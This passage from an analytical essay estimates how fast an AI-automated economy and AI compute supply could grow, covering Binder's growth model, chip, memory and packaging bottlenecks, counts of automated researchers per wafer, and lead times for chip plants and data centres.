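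Similar calculations for 17 other rich countries mostly give similar results. With coarser data and free labour, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data Binder considers unreliable.

Present methods are also not the best ones for an economy in which labour is almost free. In Part 3 of the series, Binder removes offices and other things that only human workers need, brings average plants closer to the best ones, and lets industries return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. His central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year. Removing the offices is easy to justify, but the estimates of how much engineers could cut the cost of equipment by making it less durable are much weaker, because they come from the AI model Claude and no measurements support them.

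### Getting there from today's economy

The growth rates in the table apply to an economy that already has the mix of industries that allows the fastest growth. The United States is far from that mix. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of its output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%.

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly the change could happen. The model groups the economy into 71 industries and finds the best investment plan that never lets consumption fall below today's level. Binder follows the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and power plants take so much capital to build. Without construction lags, and with everything above today's consumption reinvested, utilities reach these sizes:

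| | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current utilisation | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Emergency utilisation | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

With emergency utilisation, a half-year lag and half of all output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. With a one-year lag and 30% of output invested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

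Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most. Much of today's capital is housing, which doesn't help make steel, and people still need most of the rest. Starting with a much smaller investment causes a relatively short delay. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of GDP in automated industry doubles the economy's output in about five years, and investing only 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but automated industry's output doubles roughly every year, so about seven doublings make up the difference.

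All these times are measured from the day when robots can do every job. They also assume a planner who knows the best investment plan and carries it out without mistakes. Real investors would need time to recognise the opportunity and would build some of the wrong things. But industry may have shifted towards automation and capital goods before robots can do every job, which would shorten the transition.

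### Are chips the slow part?

A reader commenting on Part 1 suggested that the main obstacle to doubling physical capital might be doubling the output of leading-edge chips, which could be difficult to do every year with current technology. The reader still expected fairly fast industrial growth overall.

Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that his calculation estimates how fast an economy could grow once its industries are in the right proportions. In such an economy chips are a small part of all capital, so even if they were expensive and slow to make, a larger chip industry could compensate. He also said that he hadn't investigated chips in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

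The reply holds for steady growth. Suppose chip plants make up 1% of all capital and take three years to come into use. At a growth rate of 0.59, the economy must commit almost six times as much capital to them as it would without the delay. That adds about 5% to the total capital requirement, so growth slows only slightly. But the new plants produce nothing during the first three years, so building more of them can't increase chip output in that period.

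The reader answered that everything depends on whether huge spending can expand a very complex industry with long lead times. The bottleneck might also appear after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Part 3 has a simple formula for the effect of a lag, which supports the reader's concern. If factories that can reproduce themselves at a rate $r$ take $\tau$ years to come into use, they multiply at the rate $g$ that solves

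$$g=r\,e^{-g\tau}$$

With $r=1$ and a two-year lag, growth is 0.43 a year. Making the factories ten times as productive raises it only to 1.1. When the lag is long, shortening it helps much more than improving the factories.

Someone else asked whether the objection applied to all chips or only the most advanced ones. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns and are made only by ASML. Older chips don't need these machines, so they would be easier to make in larger numbers. Factory robots could perhaps run on less advanced chips, using more electricity. AI laboratories would find that harder, because they need enormous amounts of computing and chips that communicate quickly with one another.

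The data behind the calculation are too coarse to settle the dispute. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes capital stocks for only about 70 industry groups, and Binder gives every industry the capital intensity of its group. The calculation therefore assumes that a leading-edge chip plant needs as much capital per dollar of output as the average US electronics maker. This probably understates the plant's needs, since *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* puts the price of one extreme-ultraviolet machine at about $300 million. Binder's doubts about a chip bottleneck rest partly on the transition model, which is even coarser. It has only 71 industries, so it treats any electronics capacity as able to make either AI processors or circuit boards.

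The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, which is reasonable for most goods but not for leading-edge chips. Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023) find in *Hidden Exposure* that over 80% of US industrial inputs come from within the country, although dependence on foreign suppliers is greater than ordinary trade data suggest. But according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, TSMC alone made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, mostly in Taiwan. The model instead assigns growing demand for these chips to US electronics makers using 2017 methods. Binder's comparison of countries doesn't solve this problem, because it includes neither Taiwan nor South Korea. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses new international tables that separate semiconductors from the rest of electronics, and someone could repeat the calculation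 with them.

### Growth in compute without robots

The stock of AI chips already grows faster than Binder's automated economy would. Epoch AI's trend is 3.3-fold growth a year (a continuous rate of about 1.2), compared with 1.8-fold (0.59) at Binder's emergency rate. The von Neumann rate limits the economy as a whole, but a small industry can grow faster for years by buying machinery, buildings and electricity that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. AI chips also improve, while Binder holds technology fixed.

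So robots that multiply at this rate wouldn't make compute grow faster than it does now, but they would matter once AI investment had reached its maximum share of the economy. Purchases of new compute would then grow by only 37% a year if GDP growth and the fall in computing prices continued at their recent rates. If the economy grew 1.8-fold a year instead, those purchases could grow about 2.3-fold a year. This assumes that AI hardware keeps its share of output and that chip plants expand as fast as everything else.

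The result could change if replacing a worker takes more computing than Binder assumes. He starts from an estimate of the computing equivalent of a human brain, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. At his assumed rental price, the computing for one worker costs about $1,100 a year. OpenAI's median researcher uses $150,000 of inference a year at customer prices. Even if that bought the output of three people, the cost per person would be $50,000, more than 40 times Binder's figure and well beyond the tenfold increase he tested.

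The comparison may overstate the cost of running automated workers, because customer prices include a profit margin and controlling an excavator may take much less computing than research. But it suggests that the first ones could be expensive. Binder accepts that costs a thousand times higher would slow growth considerably, but expects them not to stay that high for long because inference is getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* also calls the computing requirement highly uncertain, and adds that surging demand could raise hardware prices.

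### Physical work that people still do

AI research will probably be automated well before chip plants and building sites are. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives several reasons: research tasks are less varied than physical ones, computers already hold far more data on how people do them, and they involve no physical obstacles. It also expects industry to grow more slowly than AI capabilities once both are under way. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. With abundant AI labour and current physical technology, the paper tentatively estimates a doubling time of about a year, close to Binder's result. If research is automated first, automated researchers would spend their first years using chips from plants that people build and run.

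Partial automation would help during those years. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. This works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but an office worker can't soon replace an engineer who maintains lithography machines, and the last tasks to be automated could easily be that hard to learn.

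Greater intelligence also wouldn't remove the need for physical trials. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that chip makers have to run real wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, to discover how defects arise. Even if they analysed the results perfectly, they would still have to wait for the next batch. Binder's Part 3 puts the production time for an advanced wafer at 90 days and assumes that AI could cut this to about a third.

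The claim that physical production could double every year therefore depends on near-complete automation. One reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought the analyses showed that such growth is possible but did not show how likely it is. That seems right, since input-output tables don't show when robots will be able to run a chip plant.

Compute could still grow quickly despite a shortage of human experts. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that the shortage makes a cumulative total above $10^{36}$ computing operations by 2034 unlikely. This limit is very high, because even if the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 multiplied 3.3-fold every year and each ran continuously at $10^{15}$ operations a second, they would have performed only about a fortieth of that total by the end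 of 2034.

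## How many AI chips the industry can make

A nearer limit on compute is how many chips a few companies can make in a year. An AI chip needs a processor, memory and a package that joins them. None of these can replace another, so the scarcest one limits how many chips can be made.

### From wafer to server

TSMC makes most AI processors, using ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Memory makers use the same machines, so they compete with processor makers for ASML's output when both expand. Epoch AI's component estimates start at the finished wafer, so they can't show whether ASML could keep up with demand.

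Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 2.5 million advanced wafers worldwide in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a rise of 53%. These wafers are made with 3 nm and 5 nm processes, the two generations that leading AI chips use. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from these processes by an estimated price per wafer, which is $17,000 to $22,000 for 3 nm, and scales the result up because TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity. The 3 nm counts are 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, so they may be slightly too high. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, though new plants take years to open.

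SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Micron put the worldwide market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, quarterly sales rose from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025. These figures are in dollars, so higher prices may account for part of the increase.

TSMC also does the advanced packaging. Conventional packages can't fit enough connections between a processor and its memory, so TSMC mounts both on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a process called CoWoS. Analysts' reports put its capacity at these levels:

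| End of year | Packaging wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 |

If capacity rises smoothly between the midpoints, TSMC could package about 310,000 wafers in 2024, 650,000 in 2025 and 1 million in 2026. Annual growth would slow from 2.1-fold in 2025 to 1.6-fold in 2026. For the total computing power of new chips to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each packaging wafer would have to carry about 1.6 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025.

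Companies such as Foxconn and Quanta build the packaged chips into servers and racks. This last stage doesn't look like the main limit, although the evidence is indirect and comes from one company. If server assembly were the slowest stage, finished chips would pile up in front of it. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at cost, in January 2026, but about $2.5 billion of that was probably H200s, an older chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China once it had export approval. The other $6.3 billion, which includes products unrelated to AI, is less than an eighth of what the leading chip designers spent on components in 2025.

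A shortage early in chip production takes time to affect data centres. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a processor wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale.

### Which stage is scarcest

Packaging was the tightest stage of AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. The four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used 98% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and the four companies' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025.

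The percentages are uncertain because TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity. If it ended 2025 with capacity for 65,000 wafers a month, the last quarter's figure would be about 90% instead of 84%, and with 75,000 it would be 78%. Industry reports describe stocks building up in the older form of the process in mid-2025. The newer form, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips need, remained in short supply.

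Memory is probably the scarcest input now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) says it has been the main bottleneck since 2025 and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. The four designers bought about 66% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2024 and about 90% in 2025.

Buyers' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage than that 90% figure. AI chip designers would buy most of this kind of memory even in a glut, because hardly anyone else uses it. All three makers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the lithography machines. They would have little reason to do so if they could get enough memory at the going price.

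The US designers' share rose partly because high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies could no longer buy went into American designs instead, which increased US supply more than world supply. Samsung alone shipped about $1.4 billion of this memory to China in December 2024, just as new US export controls were closing off that market.

Better processors haven't reduced the need for memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes. Its B300 has 288 and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so it has 114 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%.

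Advanced wafers have been easier to get, because AI chip designers can outbid phone and computer makers. That may change as AI chips move to the 3 nm process. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses that process, and Apple probably already buys more 3 nm wafers than the four AI chip designers combined.

### How fast computing capacity grows

The estimate that computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year comes from a simple regression. Epoch AI converted each quarter's chip sales since 2022 into H100-equivalents and fitted the line

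$$\ln C_q = a + b\,q$$

where $C_q$ is the computing capacity sold in quarter $q$. The yearly growth factor is $e^{4b}$. It comes to 3.3, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1, which means a doubling time of about seven months and a range of six to eight.

The interval reflects only how closely the quarterly figures follow the line, and the figures themselves are estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI infers them from revenue and an assumed product mix. It estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025, with a 90% range of 461,000 to 638,000. Errors in these estimates could affect the growth rate if they change when a new product arrives, but not if they stay the same from quarter to quarter.

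Two other gaps matter less. Data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024, when all makers other than Nvidia and Google had less than 10% of production. The estimate also does not account for chips wearing out, which has little effect while most of the stock is new.

Slowing growth is a larger problem for projecting the trend. According to Epoch AI, the capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The 3.3 figure averages these two periods, so 2.5 is the better starting point for a projection. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between product generations, since Nvidia had not yet reported any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

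### More chips or better chips

The growth can come from selling more chips or from selling chips that each do more. Adding up Epoch AI's estimates for all makers gives this comparison:

| | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.2-fold |
| H100-equivalents sold | 1.36 million | 3.89 million | 2.9-fold |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.60 | 1.44 | 2.4-fold |

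Nearly all the growth that year came from more powerful chips. The year was unusual because Nvidia was switching to Blackwell while Google and Amazon were phasing out small, cheap chips that had inflated the earlier count. From the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's growth was more evenly split, with the number of chips it sold growing about 1.7-fold a year and the computing power per chip about 1.9-fold.

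More recent figures for Google's chips, called TPUs, show how much growth in chip numbers depends on the period measured. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. These had the computing power of 2 million H100s. According to earlier estimates, Google received about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, with the computing power of 0.8 million H100s. Over the full year, the number of chips hardly changed, but computing power grew 2.5-fold.

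Chip counts are a poor measure of what factories have to supply, because some chips use more silicon than others. A B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s partly because it contains two large processor dies where the H100 has one. Computing power per wafer is therefore a better measure of progress than computing power per chip.

According to Epoch AI's component data, AI's share of advanced wafers was 7.1% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Given the growth in total supply, the four designers used about 2.2 times as many wafers in 2025 as in 2024. Sales of computing power grew about 2.5-fold, from 5.3 million to 13.1 million H100-equivalents, so the computing power sold per wafer rose by only about 14%. The true improvement per wafer was probably larger, because some of the 2025 wafers went into chips that Nvidia and AMD hadn't yet sold. Epoch AI's announcement of the same data also gives a share of about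 11% for both years, which would mean that wafer use grew only 1.5-fold and computing power per wafer grew 1.6-fold.

So the 2.4-fold improvement per chip corresponds to between 1.1-fold and 1.6-fold per wafer. The rest came from larger chips, which required more silicon from the factories.

### A 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. It projected the supply of chips from manufacturers' expansion plans and expected improvements in hardware. It assumed that one developer could get 10% to 40% of that supply, since other laboratories also need chips and some chips have to serve customers. Its central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for training, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

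With training runs of two to nine months, this would allow about $9\times10^{29}$ operations, with a full range of $10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$. The low end is 5,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The study treated these amounts as feasible, though developers might still decide not to pay for them.

The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including 13.1 million sold that year. The table shows how much the industry would have sold by the end of 2029 if yearly sales kept growing at a constant rate, and what 10% to 40% of the total would be:

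| Growth of yearly sales | Total sold by end of 2029 | Available to one developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 210 million | 21–86 million |
| 2.5-fold | 850 million | 85–340 million |
| 3.3-fold | 2,230 million | 220–890 million |

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the forecast's central estimate looks slightly low. A developer with a quarter of the supply would have 100 million H100-equivalents even if sales only doubled each year. If sales grew 1.6-fold a year, the rate at which packaging capacity should expand in 2026, it would have about 50 million, still well inside the forecast's range.

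The forecast's assumption about one developer's share is harder to check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of computing power. That is 11% to 14% of the 12 to 16 million that were probably running at the end of 2025, near the bottom of the assumed range. If no developer has a much larger share in 2030, reaching 100 million will require total sales to more than double every year.

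The 2024 study also identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the limits on chip production at the time, and these have turned out to be the stages that limit production most. It predicted that electricity would become a limit before chips did.

### Taking capacity from phones and computers

AI could use more chips even if the industry as a whole stopped growing, because phones, computers and other products use most of the advanced wafers. The room for this differs widely between inputs. The wafer range includes an earlier estimate by Epoch AI of about 12%:

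| Input | Share used by the four AI chip designers, 2025 | Increase if they took everything |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 10–12% | 8- to 10-fold |
| Advanced packaging | 87% | 1.15-fold |
| High-bandwidth memory | 90% | 1.1-fold |

Diverting wafers from phones to AI chips doesn't help while memory is scarce, because each AI chip needs memory as well as a processor. Most of the packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that the four designers don't use already goes into other companies' AI chips. If the four designers took it, their output would rise, but the world's total AI computing would hardly change.

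The four designers bought about 2.65 times as much high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025 as in 2024. The market grew 1.94-fold, and their share of it grew 1.36-fold. The larger share accounts for nearly a third of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Their share can grow only another 1.1-fold, so their purchases can't keep growing at that rate unless memory makers expand faster.

Memory makers can also switch production from ordinary computer memory to high-bandwidth memory. High-bandwidth memory made up about 40% of SK Hynix's revenue from computer memory at the end of 2024. If the company could convert the rest without losing revenue, its high-bandwidth memory revenue would grow to 2.5 times that level. Conversion takes longer than outbidding a phone maker for wafers, because stacking memory requires additional equipment. Samsung and Micron may have more production left to convert, since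 SK Hynix moved into high-bandwidth memory earlier.

Consumers already seem to be paying more for memory as manufacturers move capacity to AI. Alderson reports on his blog that the price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, though one product's price is weak evidence for the whole market.

If the memory shortage eased, the room in advanced wafers would become usable. How long it would last depends on how quickly AI's share $s$ of the wafers rises. To keep computing sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the share has to grow each year by the factor

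$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{s_t}=\frac{2.5}{p\,w}$$

where $p$ is the yearly growth in computing per wafer and $w$ is the yearly growth in total wafer supply. In the year to the last quarter of 2025, supply grew 1.3-fold. If each wafer yields 14% more computing every year, AI's share rises from 10% to 50% in about three years. If the yield grows 1.6-fold a year, it takes almost nine.

Half of all advanced wafers may be close to the most that can go to AI chips in practice. AI data centres also need ordinary processors and networking chips, many of them made on the same processes, so a laboratory can't use every wafer for AI chips. Buyers outside AI would also offer more for wafers as their supplies shrank. Apple, for example, can pay far more for the processor in an expensive phone than a maker of cheap phones can.

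Reallocation could therefore raise processor production perhaps fivefold over several years, but only as fast as packaging and memory production expand.

### From wafers to automated researchers

In 2025, the four designers used roughly 1,000 advanced wafers a day. The following calculation estimates how many automated researchers could run at once on the chips from one day's wafers.

1. All the wafers go into B200s. Each has two processor dies, which I take to be 800 square millimetres each, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. About 62 such dies fit on a wafer, so 1,000 wafers hold 62,000.
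2. Of these dies, 70% work, within Epoch AI's range of 50% to 85%. Packaging then succeeds 90% of the time. This leaves about 20,000 chips, provided that there is enough memory and packaging for them.
3. The chips run a model like Kimi K2.6, a large open model, at the speeds described below.
4. Each automated researcher works around the clock and produces 10 million tokens a day, or 116 a second.
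5. The chips are never idle and do nothing else. In particular, they run no experiments.

The first two steps give about 50 H100-equivalents per wafer. The average for all AI chips sold in 2025 was lower, at about 34, which is plausible because many were older designs and some wafers went into unsold stock.

The speeds in the third step come from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). It estimates how many tokens the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold in Nvidia's 72-chip racks by the end of 2025 could produce. Based on the chips' specifications, a rack should produce more than 600,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Calibrating the estimate against 111 test runs on Nvidia chips lowered it to about 400,000.

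Longer inputs sharply reduce output, because the model has to process the whole input before it starts writing and then reread the stored results for every token it writes. All the chips together could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs (about 5,900 per chip), 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs (about 1,800 per chip) and only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs (about 150 per chip). Research agents that work through large amounts of code and earlier results probably have inputs towards the long end of this range.

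The number of researchers is then

$$N=\frac{20{,}000 \times v}{T/86{,}400}$$

where $v$ is the number of tokens a chip produces per second, $T$ is the number each researcher needs per day, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Rounded, the results are:

| Tokens per researcher per day | 8,000-token inputs | 25,000-token inputs | 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million | 3 million | 250,000 |
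| 10 million | 1 million | 300,000 | 25,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 |

If each automated researcher uses ten times as many tokens, the same chips can run only a tenth as many researchers. The same is true if the model needs ten times as much computing per token, and the leading companies' own models may be larger than Kimi K2.6.

The range of token use in the table is realistic. Epoch AI calculates that $300 a day buys about 5 million output tokens at the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. At that price, the $600 a day that OpenAI's median researcher uses would buy 10 million tokens, and the $7,000 a day that its 90th-percentile researcher uses would buy almost 120 million. But those researchers still do some of the work themselves, so the figures don't measure what a fully automated researcher would need.

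With long inputs, each automated researcher needs about 2 H100-equivalents at 10 million tokens a day and about 20 at 100 million. The invented laboratory uses ten chips per copy, which falls between the two. Even under the table's most pessimistic assumptions, one day's wafers yield enough chips for 2,500 automated researchers, more than the invented laboratory employs.

The chip industry can already supply enough inference for a very large automated workforce, if laboratories allocate chips to it. With long inputs and 10 million tokens a day per researcher, 1% of the Blackwell chips in the estimate could run about 43,000 automated researchers. But each researcher would also need chips for experiments, and paying customers want the same chips. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing about 3.4-fold.

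Better measurements could replace some of these assumptions. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, has a test that replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many can run at once per megawatt of power. The number of tokens a researcher needs would still be the most uncertain figure, and it is changing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. At that pace, it grows tenfold in less than four months, while chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year take two and a half years to grow tenfold.

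## How long new chip plants, data centres and power supplies take

A laboratory that wants more chips than existing factories can make has to wait for new factories. The *lead time* is the time from the decision to invest until the new capacity is in use. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gives the start dates for three plants that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced in October 2026. One new plant in Tainan should start in the first half of 2027, the second plant in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and another Tainan plant in the first half of 2028. Even a customer with unlimited money can now do little to increase the number of wafers made in 2027.

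A company with enough money can still rent existing chips, but this doesn't add to the world's supply. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. The price is up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Around the same time, rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30%. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argues that Anthropic is likely to be worse off for having underestimated demand earlier. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing probably isn't the immediate obstacle. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry isn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even with record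 spending, partly because some of the money pays for capacity that will only open later.

A long lead time doesn't by itself slow growth, as long as somebody orders far enough ahead. If capacity is to grow by a factor $G$ every year and takes $L$ years to build, then builders must always be working on

$$G^{L}-1$$

times the capacity already in use. With growth rates from the chip industry, that comes to:

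| Yearly growth | Lead time 1 year | 2 years | 4.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (advanced wafers, 2025) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.6-fold (advanced packaging, 2026) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| 2.5-fold (new AI compute since 2024) | 1.5 | 5.3 | 61 |

Nobody will start building 61 times the world's present capacity based on a forecast. Better chips supply part of the 2.5-fold growth, so the plants needn't expand that fast. But as the table shows, the longer the lead time, the more investors have to bet on demand that hasn't appeared yet.

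### A forecast of slower growth

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an Epoch AI analysis, Second and Ho (2025) think investors won't fund a thousandfold expansion all at once, because the returns on AI are uncertain and the sums are huge. The second phase of Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers didn't believe it was possible. Second and Ho expect investors to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to look at the results of each step before paying for the next.

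Each step also takes longer than the last, because a bigger one needs things that take longer to build:

| What the laboratory has to wait for | Size of its compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
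| A major upgrade of a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

When a plant is upgraded, ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, and the rest of the time is spent installing them and getting them to work well. Building a new plant takes about three years, and permits can add more time. US environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Second and Ho expect them to matter less under current politics.

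Their rule of thumb, based on these estimates, is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They estimate that OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times implied by their rule, they put the date around 2035.

The first date is easy to reproduce. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion at 2.2-fold a year takes

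$$\frac{\ln(1000/15)}{\ln 2.2}\approx 5.3\text{ years}$$

which from September 2025 leads to the end of 2030. The second date is harder. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.8 tenfold increases, so one extra year for each gives late 2032. Epoch AI's post explains the remaining three years only by remarking that the delays "accumulate", and doesn't show the sum.

One calculation that does arrive at 2035 treats each year of growth as a separate step, which can't begin until the previous one is finished. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one (0.34 on a logarithmic scale), so each step lengthens the lead time by 0.34 years. A step that used to take one year then takes $1+0.34n$ years after $n$ steps, and the total is

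$$\int_0^{5.3}(1+0.34\,n)\,dn\approx 5.3+4.8=10.1\text{ years}$$

or late 2035. Growth would slow from 2.2-fold a year to about 1.3-fold by the end. This may not be how Second and Ho did it, but it shows what the forecast needs. If companies order the next step while the last one is still going up, the delay is closer to two years than to five.

The inputs are rough too. Near its end, the post gives 8 months per tenfold increase as if that were its estimate, and calls 4 months plausible. The same calculation gives early 2034 with 8 months and mid-2032 with 4. The starting stock also looks low. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports about 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025. At the New Carlisle data centre's cost of $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, that compute would be worth about $60 billion, including buildings and electrical equipment. Starting from $60 billion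 at the end of 2025 moves the delayed date to late 2031.

### Projects with dates

Several projects have since been finished or have firmer dates, which makes it possible to compare them with the estimates:

| Project | Estimate for its kind | What happened or should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | 1–2 years | 122 days |
| OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas | 2–3 years | about 2 years |
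| Meta's Hyperion | 2–3 years | about 3 years |
| TSMC's second Arizona plant | 4–5 years | about 4.75 years |
| TSMC's latest Tainan plant | 4–5 years | under 2 years from announcement |

xAI's Colossus data centre is a famous example of a fast build. Musk said in September 2024 that the whole project had taken 122 days, and Fortune (2024) notes that xAI had picked the site only in June. Epoch AI assumes that a typical building takes 150 days just to go from a finished roof to first operation.

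But xAI skipped some of the slow parts. According to *Colossus (supercomputer)*, builders told Musk to expect 18 to 24 months, so he looked for an empty building and found a former Electrolux factory. *Colossus 1 & 2* from gentic.news, not the strongest source, reports that a 150-megawatt substation was built in 97 days and that gas turbines, at first without permits, supplied power until the grid could supply enough. The chips also already existed. Lockwood cites Nvidia's figure of 19 days between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. Colossus shows how fast a company can fill a building when chips are available, but it is little evidence of how fast anyone can make more chips. There also aren't many empty factories with a large power supply nearby.

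The bigger sites are a better test of the estimates, and most have been near the fast end. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe aimed for 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began. By November 2026 the site had 824 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and other overheads bring the total to between 1.0 and 1.15 gigawatts, so the site was nearly on schedule. Second and Ho had expected Hyperion, Meta's Louisiana site, in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects 2028. Meta's Prometheus site began in 2017 as an ordinary data centre. Its conversion for AI should raise its power from 319 to more than 1,360 megawatts in under two years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to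 build massive AI data centers* (2026).

Lead times for chip plants vary more. TSMC announced its second Arizona plant in December 2022. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* reports that the building is complete, the machines are being installed, and production should start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. That is close to five years after the announcement, as Second and Ho would predict. But the same article reports that TSMC has only just decided to build another plant in Tainan, which should start production in the first half of 2028. Preparatory work may have begun before the announcement, but a company can evidently build much faster next to its existing plants, with its usual contractors, than in a new country. TSMC is also converting some of its 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production, which requires no construction.

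The number of plants matters as much as the time each one takes. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is building and equipping about 20 plants at once, up from four or five. If the new plants are similar in size to the earlier ones and take as long to build, four times as much capacity will open each year once the first are finished. Some of the 20 are packaging plants, so wafer output won't rise by as much.

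### Has compute slowed down?

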